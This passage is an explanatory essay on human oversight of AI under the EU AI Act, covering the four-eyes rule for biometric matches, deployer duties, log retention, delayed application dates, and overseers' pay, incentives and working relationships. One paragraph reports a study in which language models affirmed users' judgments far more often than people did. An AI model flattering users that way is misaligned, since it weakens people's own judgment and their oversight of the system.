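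For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Because either person can block the action, this version of the four-eyes principle lowers the pair's threshold for intervening. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

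The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. However, the phrase "reason to consider" leaves the deployer to judge how strong the evidence must be.

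Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. An auditor could use the logs to recheck cases that overseers left alone. Six months may be too short where faults surface only at a yearly audit, as duplicates do at Paul's company.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

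### What the Act leaves to employers

The Act covers in some detail whether overseers can see a fault and have the power to act on it, but it hardly addresses whether they are willing to. Neither article mentions pay, performance targets or reprisals, and Article 26 explicitly preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources. An employer could train its overseers, give them a working stop button and still rank them by how rarely they use it.

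"Necessary support" might cover protection from that kind of ranking, and other employment laws may also apply. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question. Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14 may offer another basis for this protection. According to Leiden University's (2026) summary, she organizes the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and work environment. A workplace that punishes overrides is arguably a bad environment, but nobody knows whether a court would agree.

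The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in its guidance on meaningful human review, tells organizations to give staff the appropriate "authority, incentives and support" to override an AI system's decision. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs genuine permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

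EDPS's 2025 paper covers working conditions in the most detail. It says overseers should have stable contracts, fair pay and enough time for each review, and shouldn't be afraid to override the system. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it can't fill the gap in the Act. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Hit and false alarm rates would be a sensible start, because a regulator could then ask a deployer for evidence that its overseers catch faults, rather than just proof that it has overseers.

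### Relations among people

The Act treats oversight mainly as a relationship between a person and a system. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relations among people. Banks draws on research in radiology, policing, finance and law suggesting that expertise develops through dealings with others rather than belonging to the individual alone. If so, an overseer's ability to catch errors depends on colleagues, developers and the people the decisions affect.

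AI may weaken those ties. Banks suggests that professionals who receive a confident score or a fluent answer will ask colleagues for advice less often, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. People who get used to agreement may find criticism harder to take. This part of the argument is plausible, but the study did not measure how well users oversee AI.

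Overseers seem to want contact with one another. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Afterwards, they asked for a clear description of their role and for ways to compare notes with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether talking to peers would help them catch more errors.

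Good relations with colleagues can raise d′, because a colleague may know that a certain supplier often bills twice. They can also make a false alarm worse for the overseer personally, as they did for the Ontario nurses who didn't want to go behind a doctor's back. Banks accepts that useful relationships may involve conflict and values them partly for that reason. A junior overseer may find it harder to value that conflict if the other person decides on promotions.

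The people affected by decisions can also report errors, and EDPS recommends giving them appeal routes and a way to report anonymously. Their reports will be uneven, because a supplier who has been paid twice may say nothing. A company that relied on complaints alone would hear about most of Paul's false alarms and few of his misses.

Banks's argument is therefore a reason not to isolate overseers, but it doesn't require them to report to the team whose system they watch. Paul could sit beside the payments staff, ask them about odd invoices and talk to the software's developers every week, while someone outside the team handled the complaints and wrote his appraisal.
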